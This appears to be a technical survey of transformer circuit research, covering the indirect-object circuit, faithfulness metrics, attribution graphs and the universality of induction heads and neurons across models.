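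1. Run the model on the original sentence and on a version with three unrelated names, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi gave a drink to".
2. Insert one head's output from the second run into the first, but only into the input of a chosen receiver, such as the logits or a later head's queries. All other heads before the receiver keep their original outputs.
3. Recompute everything after the receiver and measure how much the logit difference changes.

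Ordinary activation patching changes the input to every later component, so it cannot separate a head's direct effect from its effects through other heads.

With the logits as the receiver, three heads caused a large drop. These "name movers" gave "Mary" an average of 59% of their attention. They copied over 95% of the names they were tested on, compared with under 20% for an average head. The researchers then made the name movers' queries the receiver, found four more heads, and repeated the process.

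| Group of heads | Where they act | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | "went", after the first "John" | Record that "John" came before |
| Duplicate-token | Second "John" | Attend to the first "John" and pass on its position |
| Induction | Second "John" | Attend to "went" and pass on the position of the first "John" |
| S-inhibition | Final "to" | Collect this information and turn the name movers away from "John" |
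| Name mover | Final "to" | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover | Final "to" | Attend to a name and lower its logit |
| Backup name mover | Final "to" | Take over the copying if the name movers are missing |

The circuit uses its induction heads to signal where "John" first appeared, whereas the usual account predicts that they would promote "went" after the second "John". Wang and colleagues replaced the output of the induction and duplicate-token heads with output that signalled a different position. This reduced the logit difference by at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads did. Replacement output from sentences with different names in the same positions had less than 8% of that effect. The prefix-matching score correctly identifies the induction heads but does not measure how later components use their output.

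The circuit contains only attention heads. The model could still do the task with any single feed-forward layer except the first removed, but not with all the feed-forward layers after the first removed. The task therefore depends on feed-forward computation that the circuit leaves out.

### Faithful, complete and minimal

To test the circuit, the researchers replaced every head outside it with its average output on sentences with three unrelated names. This keeps grammatical information but removes the information about which name is repeated. If $F(C)$ is the average logit difference with only circuit $C$ intact, and $M$ is the full model, they wanted the circuit to meet three criteria:

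- Faithfulness: $F(C)$ is close to $F(M)$. The gap was 0.46, so the circuit reproduced 87% of the model's logit difference.
- Completeness: removing any set of heads $K$ has the same result in the circuit as in the model, so $|F(C\setminus K) - F(M\setminus K)|$ is small.
- Minimality: every head in the circuit makes a difference, at least after some other heads are removed. The smallest effect was about 1% of the original logit difference.

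Completeness matters because a model may have two routes to the same answer. A circuit with only one of the routes can still be fully faithful. If researchers then remove that route from both the circuit and the model, the circuit fails, but the model still works through the other route.

The indirect-object circuit looked complete when the researchers removed random sets of heads or whole groups. But when they searched for the worst case, they found sets whose removal made the circuit and the model differ by up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. These sets mixed heads from several groups and usually had no obvious interpretation.

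A smaller circuit, without the backup and negative heads, came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference. Judged by faithfulness alone, it is a better explanation than the larger circuit, but it leaves out heads that affect the result. Removing the three name movers from the full model lowered the logit difference by only 5% because the backup heads took over. The smaller circuit cannot reproduce this effect.

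If the model relies on detecting repeated names, as the circuit suggests, repeating "Mary" should cause more errors. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" raised the share of cases in which the model ranked the wrong name above the right one from 0.7% to 23.4%. When the added sentence was about John instead, the error rate fell to 0.4%. The researchers concede that someone could have found such examples without knowing the circuit.

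### Why the same circuit gets different scores

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, rescored the indirect-object circuit with small changes to the method. The original score of 87% came from mean-ablating whole heads (replacing their outputs with averages) at particular token positions. When they ablated the connections between heads instead, the median score rose well above 100%, even though this tests the proposed circuit more closely. Ablating at all token positions lowered the score.

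A circuit's score even depends on whether we average before or after calculating percentages. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Both average 2.5, so the circuit scores 100% if we average first. If we calculate the percentage for each prompt first, we get 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Scores on individual prompts varied widely in the real data too, and a few were in the tens of thousands of per cent. A circuit can therefore match the model on average while matching it poorly on many individual prompts.

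Miller and colleagues argue that some of these choices have no correct answer because they define different tasks. They illustrate this with a tiny hand-built transformer that calculates what share of the preceding characters are "x". One of its connections carries only positional information, which is the same for every input. Setting the connection to zero breaks the model, but replacing its value with the value from another input changes nothing, so the connection belongs to the circuit only under the first test. Likewise, zero ablation of GPT-2 tests for a circuit that also works out that a name should come next, while mean ablation supplies that information.

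Circuits made of learned features can have faithfulness scores even further from 100%. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a faithfulness of 3.48 for one circuit and 0.07 for another. The first circuit's logit difference was about three and a half times the full model's.

### A head that suppresses copying

One of the negative name movers, head 10.7 (head 7 of layer 10, counting from zero), seems to make GPT-2 worse at the indirect-object task. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues studied it on ordinary web text in *Copy Suppression* (2023) and found that it usually helps. In "All's fair in love and", earlier components predict a second "love". The head detects this prediction, attends back to the first "love" and lowers its logit, which leaves more probability for "war". It lowers the logit for "Mary" in the indirect-object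 task because the name movers have likewise already predicted a word that appears earlier in the text.

The weights support this account. For 84.7% of tokens in the vocabulary, when the head attends to the token, that token's logit is among the ten logits that the head lowers most. For 95.7%, a query that represents a prediction of the token matches that token's key better than any other key.

To measure how much of the head's behaviour this explains, McDougall and colleagues removed everything else it does. They kept only its output from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was most strongly predicting, and only the part of that output that lowered the token's own logit. They then compared the change in the model's predictions, $D_{\text{kept}}$, with the change from averaging out the head's entire direct effect, $D_{\text{removed}}$:

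$$\text{effect explained} = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{kept}}}{D_{\text{removed}}} = 76.9\%$$

This is unusually good evidence that a head has one main job, because it covers general text and not just one task. But almost a quarter of the head's direct effect is still unexplained, and the account does not predict how strongly the head will act in a given context. The case also shows how a narrow task can mislead, since someone who studied only the indirect-object sentences might conclude that the head exists to favour wrong answers.

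Copy suppression also explains part of the self-repair in this task. When researchers remove the name movers, the two negative heads have less to suppress. These heads account for 39% of the compensation by later components, mostly because they stop lowering the right name's logit.

### Attribution graphs

Whole heads are coarse units, and the indirect-object circuit leaves out feed-forward layers. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, address both problems by tracing connections between learned features. They replace the feed-forward layers with a cross-layer transcoder, a type of transcoder in which each feature reads from the stream at one layer but can contribute to the output of that feed-forward layer and all later ones. If $a^{k}$ contains the activities of the features that read at layer $k$, the reconstructed output of feed-forward layer $\ell$ is

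$$\hat y^{\ell} = \sum_{k\le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{k\to\ell}\, a^{k}$$

The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which an average of 235 were active per token. Its normalised reconstruction error was 21.7%. To correct for this error on a given prompt, the researchers add error terms equal to the difference between the real and reconstructed outputs. They also hold the attention patterns and normalisation divisors at their values from the real run. The resulting model has exactly the same activations and logits as the original model on that prompt.

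With everything else fixed, the effect of a source feature $s$ on a target feature $t$ is linear:

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\, w_{s\to t}$$

Here $a_s$ is the source's activity, and $w_{s\to t}$ adds up all the paths between the two features through the residual stream and the OV circuits of attention heads. These effects are the edges of an attribution graph. Suppose a "Dallas" feature has an activity of 3, and one head puts 80% of its attention on that feature's position and connects it to a "Texas" feature with a strength of 0.5. The edge is $3 \times 0.8 \times 0.5 = 1.2$. If other features contribute 0.5 and an error term contributes 0.3, the "Texas" feature receives 2.0 in total, and the 15% from the error term is unexplained.

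This applies the path expansion of Elhage and colleagues to a model with feed-forward layers, again with attention patterns fixed. In an attribution graph, however, the paths start and end at features, and the heads' contributions are included in the edges rather than listed as separate terms. The graph can therefore show that "Dallas" activates "Texas", but not which heads carried the information.

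A full graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt. The researchers typically remove about 90% of the nodes, which reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%. They also group similar features by hand.

### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) uses this method to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The graph contains both a direct route, which uses a memorised link between Dallas and Austin, and a two-step route, which first works out that Dallas is in Texas. In the two-step route, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, the word "capital" activates features that promote the names of capitals, and these two groups of features together activate features that promote "Austin".

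The graph describes the substitute model, so the researchers tested it by changing features in the real model. Inhibiting the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but barely affected those that promote capitals, and the model named other state capitals. When they inhibited the features that promote capitals, the model gave answers that were not capitals. They then replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features, which they had found using a prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". The replacement is the most convincing test because its expected result was a specific new answer. It shows that the model can use the two-step route, but does not measure how much of the original answer came from the shortcut.

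Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them "satisfying insight" into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They describe their published examples as success cases and a biased sample. They found features for a planned rhyme in about half of the rhyming poems they studied. In the rest, either the model had not planned a rhyme or the transcoder had missed the features, and they could not tell which.

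### Why heads attend where they do

An attribution graph that holds attention patterns fixed can't explain why heads attend to particular tokens. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The original graph shows only that this output came from the earlier "Sally", so it misses the main part of induction, which is how the heads locate that token.

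Kamath and colleagues filled this gap by decomposing attention scores. If the stream at the query position is a sum of features $f_m$ with activities $a_m$, and the stream at the key position is a sum of features $g_n$ with activities $b_n$, then the score is

$$\sum_{m,n} a_m b_n\, f_m^{T}\, W_{QK}\, g_n$$

plus terms for biases and errors. Elhage and colleagues had split attention scores in a similar way, using the outputs of earlier heads instead of features. Kamath and colleagues also calculate how much each head contributes to each edge.

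In the "Aunt Sally" example, the heads that copy "Sally" attend both to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles. Other heads have already marked "Sally" as an aunt's name by matching a first name with the title before it. When the researchers weakened the "name of an aunt or uncle" features at "Sally" only in the keys of the important heads (about 3–10% of all heads), the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead. This mechanism resembles the two-head induction algorithm, but it matches categories of words instead of exact tokens and uses many heads.

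The method also revealed a mechanism for checking whether a statement is correct. When the model is given "The color of a banana is yellow?", one set of heads attends from "yellow" to "banana" because the two match. If "yellow" is replaced with "red", a different set attends to "banana" because the two do not match. Changing the colour features in these heads' queries was enough to change the model's answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads seemed to distinguish correct from incorrect sums in questions such as "18+5=23?".

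This explains individual scores, but the final attention weights also depend on competition between positions, which researchers still have to inspect by hand. The method also builds its graphs from sparse autoencoders instead of transcoders, so effects through feed-forward layers are no longer linear.

Others have tried to make attention easier to trace. Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, look for the low-dimensional signals that cause a head to attend to a token. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) attributes attention scores to interpretable parts and measures how much remains unexplained. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) instead trains GPT-2 further so that each token attends to fewer others. In ten attribution graphs, accounting for 90% of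 the effects then took 3.4 times fewer heads and 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions than in the original model.

### When the graph and the model differ

The error terms ensure that a graph reproduces the model's output, but they have no inputs, so tracing stops at them. When Ameisen and colleagues disguised a request for malware with scrambled spelling and capitals, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers could not trace why the model refused.

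The substitute model can also reach the right output by a different route from the original model. For "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders, which cover one layer each, produce a chain of seven steps in which "Copenhagen" features activate one another. The cross-layer transcoder collapses this chain into features in the first layer. The shorter graph is easier to read, but it misrepresents the mechanism if the original model amplifies "Copenhagen" step by step. In tests, individual changes had similar effects in the two models one layer later (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the differences grew considerably over further layers.

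Features may also be too narrow to serve as the natural units of a circuit. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active for all twelve. Larger transcoders produced narrower features. Grouping features by hand makes up for this, but different researchers could group them differently.

### Back to neurons

Arora and colleagues repeated the Dallas example in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct using ordinary neurons. Their method selected 257 neurons, from which they picked 23 with meaningful descriptions. These formed six groups that matched the ones in Claude, and changing the activity of any group except "state" changed the model's top answer. For most of 50 similar questions, adjusting a single neuron made the model name the state instead of its capital.

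Ameisen and colleagues found that transcoder features outperform neurons, but they compared them only with neurons above a threshold of activity. Arora and colleagues object that this did not test how well neurons work with the same tracing method. Their own results show that the steps in this example can be found without learned features, but the circuit is still not easy to read. For subject–verb agreement, they needed about 100,000 connections to reproduce over 80% of the model's preference for the right verb.

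Much of the work since then has aimed to automate more of circuit tracing and reduce the compute it needs. *Circuit-Tracer* (2025) is an open library tested on models with up to 14 billion parameters. Researchers from five organisations have published replications and extensions of attribution graphs on Neuronpedia, an interpretability website. *CLT-Forge* (2026) trained a cross-layer transcoder for Llama-3.2-1B in 17 hours on eight GPUs. Its transcoders reproduce about 70–80% of the variance in feed-forward outputs.

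People still often have to interpret the graphs. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends the method to a version of Google's Gemma 3 that processes images, but relies on human experts to derive the final circuit from each graph. In *ADAG* (2026), Arora and colleagues automate this step by grouping neurons according to their causes and effects and having a language model describe each group. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) looks for groups of neurons that support recurring behaviours, so researchers do not have to start from one chosen prompt at a time.

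## Comparing components across models

Most of the accounts above come from one model or a few related ones. When researchers call a component universal, they may mean that other models have a component that behaves the same way, that it works by the same mechanism, or that those models depend on it just as much. Each claim needs its own evidence. For example, attention patterns on repeated random tokens can show that a model has induction heads, but not that previous-token heads supply their keys or that copying fails without the induction heads.

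Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, distinguish four ways two networks can be alike: they can produce the same outputs, compute them by the same steps, contain the same information, or have individual components that do the same specialised job. Two models could therefore share an algorithm even if one uses two heads for a step and the other uses ten.

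### Where induction heads appear

The first of these claims is well supported for induction heads. *Reading Without a Reader* measured the highest prefix-matching score in each of eight small models from the GPT-2, OPT and Pythia families. These scores ranged from 0.869 in Pythia-70M to 0.978 in Pythia-160M, while a random head would score about 0.011. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) found a head with a score of 0.94 in Gemma-2-2B, which uses grouped-query attention and rotary positions. On ordinary text, this head ranked 203rd of 208 on a measure of context-specific activity. Induction heads in GPT-2 show similarly little activity when there is little to copy.

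The number of these heads varies between models. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu (2026) counted heads that attend at least 50 times as strongly to the token after an earlier occurrence of the current token as to other positions. Pythia-410M had 11, while the larger Pythia-1B had three. OLMo 1B, an open model from another family, also had three, and OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters for each token, had four.

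Architecture also affects how many induction heads a model has. In *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026), models with 1.7 billion parameters and a built-in copying module had four induction heads, while ordinary models of the same size had 13–15. The models with the module still copied random sequences better. A model may therefore have few induction heads because another component does the copying.

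Different heads can perform the same function in separate training runs of the same model. Xu trained a 51-million-parameter model six times on simple stories that sometimes included a code word for the model to recall later. In one run, recall depended mostly on four heads in the first layer. Removing them lowered accuracy from 84.3% to 15.1%, while removing four others from that layer had no effect. In the other five runs, Xu's method selected heads in the last three of the eight layers.

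In one of those five runs, however, removing the first-layer heads with the same numbers as in the first run lowered accuracy from 52.6% to 25.1%, about as much as removing the heads selected for that run. This result is hard to interpret because head numbers have no meaning across independent runs, and Xu reports no test of other first-layer heads in that run.

Heads can be more stable when training continues on new data. Xu tracked a 124-million-parameter model as its training data switched from one collection of English web text to another, and the same five heads met the induction threshold before and after the second phase. That phase was short and the two collections were similar, so the result may not hold when the new data is code or another language.

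Previous-token heads also appear across random seeds and model sizes. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) found that they form earlier, strengthen faster and reach higher peaks in larger models. Aoyama and colleagues found no comparable effect of size on when induction heads form, so the earlier formation of previous-token heads may not make the whole circuit form sooner.

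### Evidence for a shared mechanism

If induction heads work in the standard way, removing previous-token heads should stop them from finding the right token. Xu tested this by removing eight or nine strong previous-token heads from each of three models. The share of correct answers on an induction test fell from 4.05% to zero in Pythia-1B, from 1.00% to zero in OLMo and from 4.80% to 0.30% in OLMoE.

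This fits the standard mechanism, but previous-token heads also have other functions, and the test does not isolate what they contribute to the induction heads' keys. The comparison with random heads may also be unreliable, because Xu reports exactly the same control results here as for removing induction heads, although the two groups differ in size and include different layers.

Components can also be compared using the models' weights. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, calculated Elhage and colleagues' composition score for every eligible pair of heads in seven models, the largest with 6.9 billion parameters. For randomly oriented weights, the squared score averages exactly $1/d$, where $d$ is the model's width, which gives a common baseline for models of different widths. In GPT-2 small, the same previous-token head had the highest K-composition score with each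 of the five strongest induction heads.

Removing that previous-token head alone destroyed only 1.9% of the model's copying ability, by Wang's measure. Wang had also used the scores to sort heads into groups. The group containing this head and the five induction heads had 24 other members. Removing those 24 destroyed 13.5% of the copying ability, and removing them together with the previous-token head destroyed 72.9%, even though all five induction heads were still in place. The group seems to have several ways of supplying what the induction heads need, so a small effect from removing one previous-token head does not refute the mechanism.

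Elhage and colleagues expected virtual attention heads, which arise through V-composition, to matter more in larger models. In each of Wang's seven models, the same scores put V-composition significantly below chance for 50–65% of head pairs and significantly above chance for only 21–32%. A few strong connections could still matter, but there is no sign in the weights that V-composition becomes the norm at 6.9 billion parameters.

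### Why ablations disagree about importance

Xu found that removing three or four induction heads almost eliminated correct answers in Pythia-1B, OLMo and OLMoE. Wang removed five heads from each of six models, which reduced their copying ability by 3.6% to 63.7%. In *Reading Without a Reader*, removing a single head often had little effect. These results look inconsistent, but we can compare them on the same model because all three studies include Pythia-160M.

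| Study | Heads removed from Pythia-160M | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Reading Without a Reader* | The strongest one, set to zero | Completing a copied sequence | Copying score about 9% lower |
| Wang | The strongest five, replaced with their averages | 128 random tokens followed by the same 128 | 60% of the copying gain destroyed |
| Xu | Two, set to zero | One repeated pair among 256 tokens | Correct answers fell from 4.7% to 0.05% |

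Both of the heads Xu removed are among Wang's five. Wang therefore removed everything that Xu did and three more heads, yet reports a smaller percentage effect. The measures explain much of the difference. Wang defines the copying gain as

$$G = L_{\text{first}} - L_{\text{second}}$$

where $L_{\text{first}}$ and $L_{\text{second}}$ are the average losses on the first and second blocks of tokens. The share destroyed is $1 - G_{\text{after}}/G_{\text{before}}$. In GPT-2 small, the losses were 12.61 and 0.21 before the ablation, which is a gain of 12.40. Afterwards they were 12.51 and 7.65, a gain of 4.86, so the ablation destroyed 61%. But a rise in loss from 0.21 to 7.65 lowers the typical probability of the right token from 81% to about 0.05%. Accuracy would probably have been close to zero, although by Wang's measure over a third of the gain remained.

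Xu counts an answer as correct only when the right token is the model's top prediction. This makes any damage from the ablation look more complete, especially since the models already did poorly on the test. OLMo solved 20 of 2,000 problems before the ablation and one afterwards. Wang's prompts are also easier than Xu's because, after the first few tokens of the second block, the model can match a long sequence instead of a single token.

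Xu and Wang also chose heads differently. Xu removed every head above a threshold, which leaves fewer similar heads to take over, while Wang always removed five. GPT-2 medium can copy without its five strongest induction heads, but not without the group of 47 that contains them. Removing the five destroyed 4.7% of the gain, while removing all 47 destroyed 93.4%. Removing random groups of the same size destroyed about 2%.

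The larger groups are less informative in some of the other models. The group contains 184 of 720 heads in GPT-2 large and 443 of 1,024 in Pythia-2.8B. In GPT-2 large, removing 184 random heads destroyed 20–24% of the gain. The largest loss from removing five heads, 63.7%, was in GPT-Neo-125M, but removing 32 random heads from outside the group destroyed 63.5% in the same model, which Wang treats as a caveat rather than as evidence.

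Xu's controls also have problems. In OLMoE, removing random heads from the same layers lowered the share of correct answers from 4.80% to 1.30%, which means that much of the damage was not specific to induction heads. In a related test on Pythia-1B, removing one random set of heads raised the share from 4.05% to 36.05%, and eight other random sets gave results between 0.65% and 28.3%. Removing random heads can therefore raise or lower this share by more than the entire effect under study.

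A strong induction score is also a poor guide to a head's importance. Across the eight models in *Reading Without a Reader*, the correlation between a model's highest score and its benefit from context was 0.57, which was not statistically significant ($p = 0.139$). GPT-2 medium's top head scored 0.964, yet removing it barely affected copying. In five of the models, the feed-forward layer at the same depth as the top head mattered more than the head did. The head mattered more in the other three, OPT-125M, Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, which were also the only models where removing the head had a significant effect.

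Despite these problems, the studies consistently show that some small and medium-sized models depend heavily on a few induction heads, while others have many other heads that can replace them. A model's size does not predict how heavily it depends on a few heads. Removing five heads did far less damage in GPT-2 medium than in GPT-2 small, but it still eliminated 41.3% of the gain in the larger Pythia-2.8B.

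### Heads that serve many tasks

A head can also be universal in the sense that it contributes to many tasks in one model. Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, looked for important heads in three Llama and three Qwen models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They removed random sets of heads and used regression to estimate each head's effect on accuracy. This took 100 or 200 evaluations in most cases, whereas removing heads one at a time would take 1,024 for Llama-3.1-8B.

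Most of the selected heads were specific to one kind of task. In Qwen-2.5-7B, zeroing five of them lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by 60.5 percentage points but lowered average accuracy on four general tests by only 1.0. The method also has some independent support, because two of the heads it selected in Llama-3.1-8B had already been linked to arithmetic by Nikankin and colleagues, who found that those heads attend to the numbers in a sum. Removing just these two lowered accuracy on GSM8K by 35%. But performance was poor when the task-specific heads were kept and most others were removed, so the selected heads are necessary but not sufficient.

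The heads that affected many tasks were mostly in the first two layers. They appeared in all three Llama models and two of the three Qwen models. Zeroing one of them in the second layer of Llama-3.1-8B lowered mathematics accuracy by 81.3 points, coding by 63.4 and the general tests by 37.9. The model then repeated sentences and returned the same function for unrelated programming problems. These failures suggest the head supports text generation in general, but some of the damage may be a side effect of zeroing.

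The three heads of this kind in Llama-3.1-8B have the same layer and head numbers as three of the four in Llama-3.2-1B. This match is weak evidence that models independently develop the same component, because Meta created the smaller model partly by pruning the larger one and the heads may have been inherited.

Bair and colleagues also conclude that larger models localise abilities more strongly, but their results are mixed. Removing five mathematics heads lowered Qwen-2.5-14B's score by 23.3 points, compared with 31.7 for the 3-billion-parameter version and 60.5 for the 7-billion one. For coding, the smallest Qwen model had the largest drop.

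### Neurons that recur across random seeds

The best test of whether neurons are universal compares models that differ as little as possible. Gurnee and colleagues used five GPT-2 medium models trained on the same data from different random starting weights. For each neuron in one model, they searched each of the other four for the neuron whose activity correlated most strongly with that neuron's activity over 100 million tokens.

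Some correlation would occur even if individual neurons had no special role, so they also mixed each layer's neurons with a random matrix and repeated the search. They averaged over the other four models and subtracted:

$$\text{excess correlation} = \text{mean best correlation} - \text{mean best correlation after mixing}$$

A neuron with an average best match of 0.8 and a baseline of 0.2 has an excess of 0.6. The researchers called neurons with an excess above 0.5 universal. Only 1,253 of 98,304 neurons, or about 1.3%, met this criterion. The share was similar in Pythia-160M but 4.16% in GPT-2 small.

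Universal neurons usually had clear interpretations. Some responded to a particular letter, to a comma as the previous token, or to medical text. One lowered the probability of numbers between 1700 and 2050, which often represent years. Universal neurons were active less often than others in the same layer and typically had larger weights. Neurons tended to have their closest match at a similar depth in the other models.

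The models may share more than 1% of what they represent because, in superposition, one model might encode a feature mainly in a single neuron while another spreads it over many. Individual neurons would then fail to match even though both models contain the feature. In 2025, Lan and colleagues found significant similarity between autoencoder features from different language models, which is consistent with this explanation.

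Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, followed five GPT-2 small models during training. The share of universal neurons rose from 4.74% after 100,000 steps to 5.71% after 300,000, and over 80% of the neurons that qualified at one snapshot still qualified at the next. The share depends heavily on the threshold, and at 300,000 steps it was 11.33% with a threshold of 0.4 and 2.41% with a threshold of 0.6. The study supports the earlier result for GPT-2 small but does not independently replicate it in another model family.

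Nandan and colleagues also report that zeroing all universal neurons changed predictions substantially, whereas zeroing all the others had minimal effect. If that is right, GPT-2 small would hardly need about 95% of its feed-forward neurons, which is surprising because earlier experiments found that it could not complete even the indirect-object sentences without its feed-forward layers after the first. The damage was also concentrated in the first layer, so the overall comparison is weak evidence about universal neurons in other layers. Until someone repeats the experiment, it is better evidence that universal neurons matter than that the others do not.

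### Circuits that models reuse

Circuits can recur even when their individual parts differ. In 2023, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick found the indirect-object circuit of GPT-2 small in GPT-2 medium as well. They also found that the larger model reuses most of it for a seemingly unrelated task, naming the colour of an object from a short description. About 78% of the attention heads in the two circuits were the same. When they adjusted four middle-layer heads so that the circuit behaved more as it does on indirect objects, GPT-2 medium's accuracy on the colour task rose from 49.6% to 93.7%. This intervention is stronger evidence of a common mechanism than the overlap, because two tasks could use the same heads in different ways.

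In 2024, Tigges and colleagues studied how circuits change during training, using Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens. Individual heads gained and lost roles, but the overall algorithm stayed the same. Models of different sizes also developed the same kinds of component after similar numbers of tokens. A description of the algorithm may therefore remain correct during further training even if a list of the heads involved goes out of date.

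All those models belong to one family and learned from the same data, so this agreement may not extend to other families. In a companion study that Xu summarises, Pythia-1B, OLMo and OLMoE performed the same tasks, including identifying indirect objects, mainly with heads whose attention patterns differed between models. Gurnee and colleagues cite experiments in which toy models learned different algorithms for the same task. Arora and colleagues, however, found groups of neurons in Llama that matched the steps from Dallas to Austin in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Whether two models share an algorithm seems to depend on the task and on how detailed the description of the algorithm is.

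### Beyond standard transformers

Mamba, a state-space model, has no attention heads. It updates a running summary of the text instead of looking back at earlier tokens. In 2024, Junxuan Wang and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to compare Mamba with a transformer and found that most features had a similar counterpart in the other model. Mamba also had an induction circuit analogous in structure to the transformer's, although it writes information about a token into its running summary at the next position. Because the two models have quite different components, the similarity between their circuits is evidence for a shared algorithm.

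Other changes to the architecture keep attention but alter how much a model relies on particular heads. Kapl and colleagues found that grown and looped transformers consistently relied more on induction heads than ordinary transformers did, but the difference for function vector heads varied with the model and its size. OLMoE replaces the ordinary feed-forward layer with experts, so finding induction heads there tests a smaller change than finding the circuit in Mamba. None of these comparisons includes a hybrid model, which combines attention with state-space layers. Barez and colleagues list transfer beyond transformers among the field's open problems.

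### Which models researchers have tested

The evidence covers many model families but a narrow range of sizes.

| Component or finding | Families | Largest model |
|---|---|---|
| Induction heads, removed to test importance | GPT-2, OPT, GPT-Neo, Pythia, OLMo, Llama, InternLM2, Mistral, Gemma and others | 20 billion parameters |
| Heads for particular tasks | Llama, Qwen | 14 billion |
| Function vector heads, removed to test importance | GPT-2, Pythia, Llama 2 and Kapl and colleagues' models | 7 billion |
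| When induction heads form | GPT-2-style models, Pythia | 6.9 billion |
| Individual neurons matched across seeds | GPT-2, Pythia | A few hundred million |

DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has 552 billion parameters, nearly 28 times as many as the biggest model in the table. Apart from tests of built-in memories such as Engram, hardly any published work removes or compares components in models of that size. Most of the work studies open models. Claude 3.5 Haiku is an exception, but it dates from 2024 and Anthropic has not disclosed its size. Outside researchers cannot repeat the experiments without its weights.

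Memory and computing time also limit which models can be compared. Wang calculated the composition scores for Pythia-6.9B in minutes on one consumer graphics card, but left the model out of the head ablations because running it required about 55 gigabytes of memory and the machine had 45. Bair and colleagues greatly reduced the number of runs by sampling random sets of heads, but each run still needed the whole model, and the results were less reliable. With 100 evaluations on Llama-3.1-8B, their method recovered on average only a third of the five most important mathematics heads found by testing every head separately.
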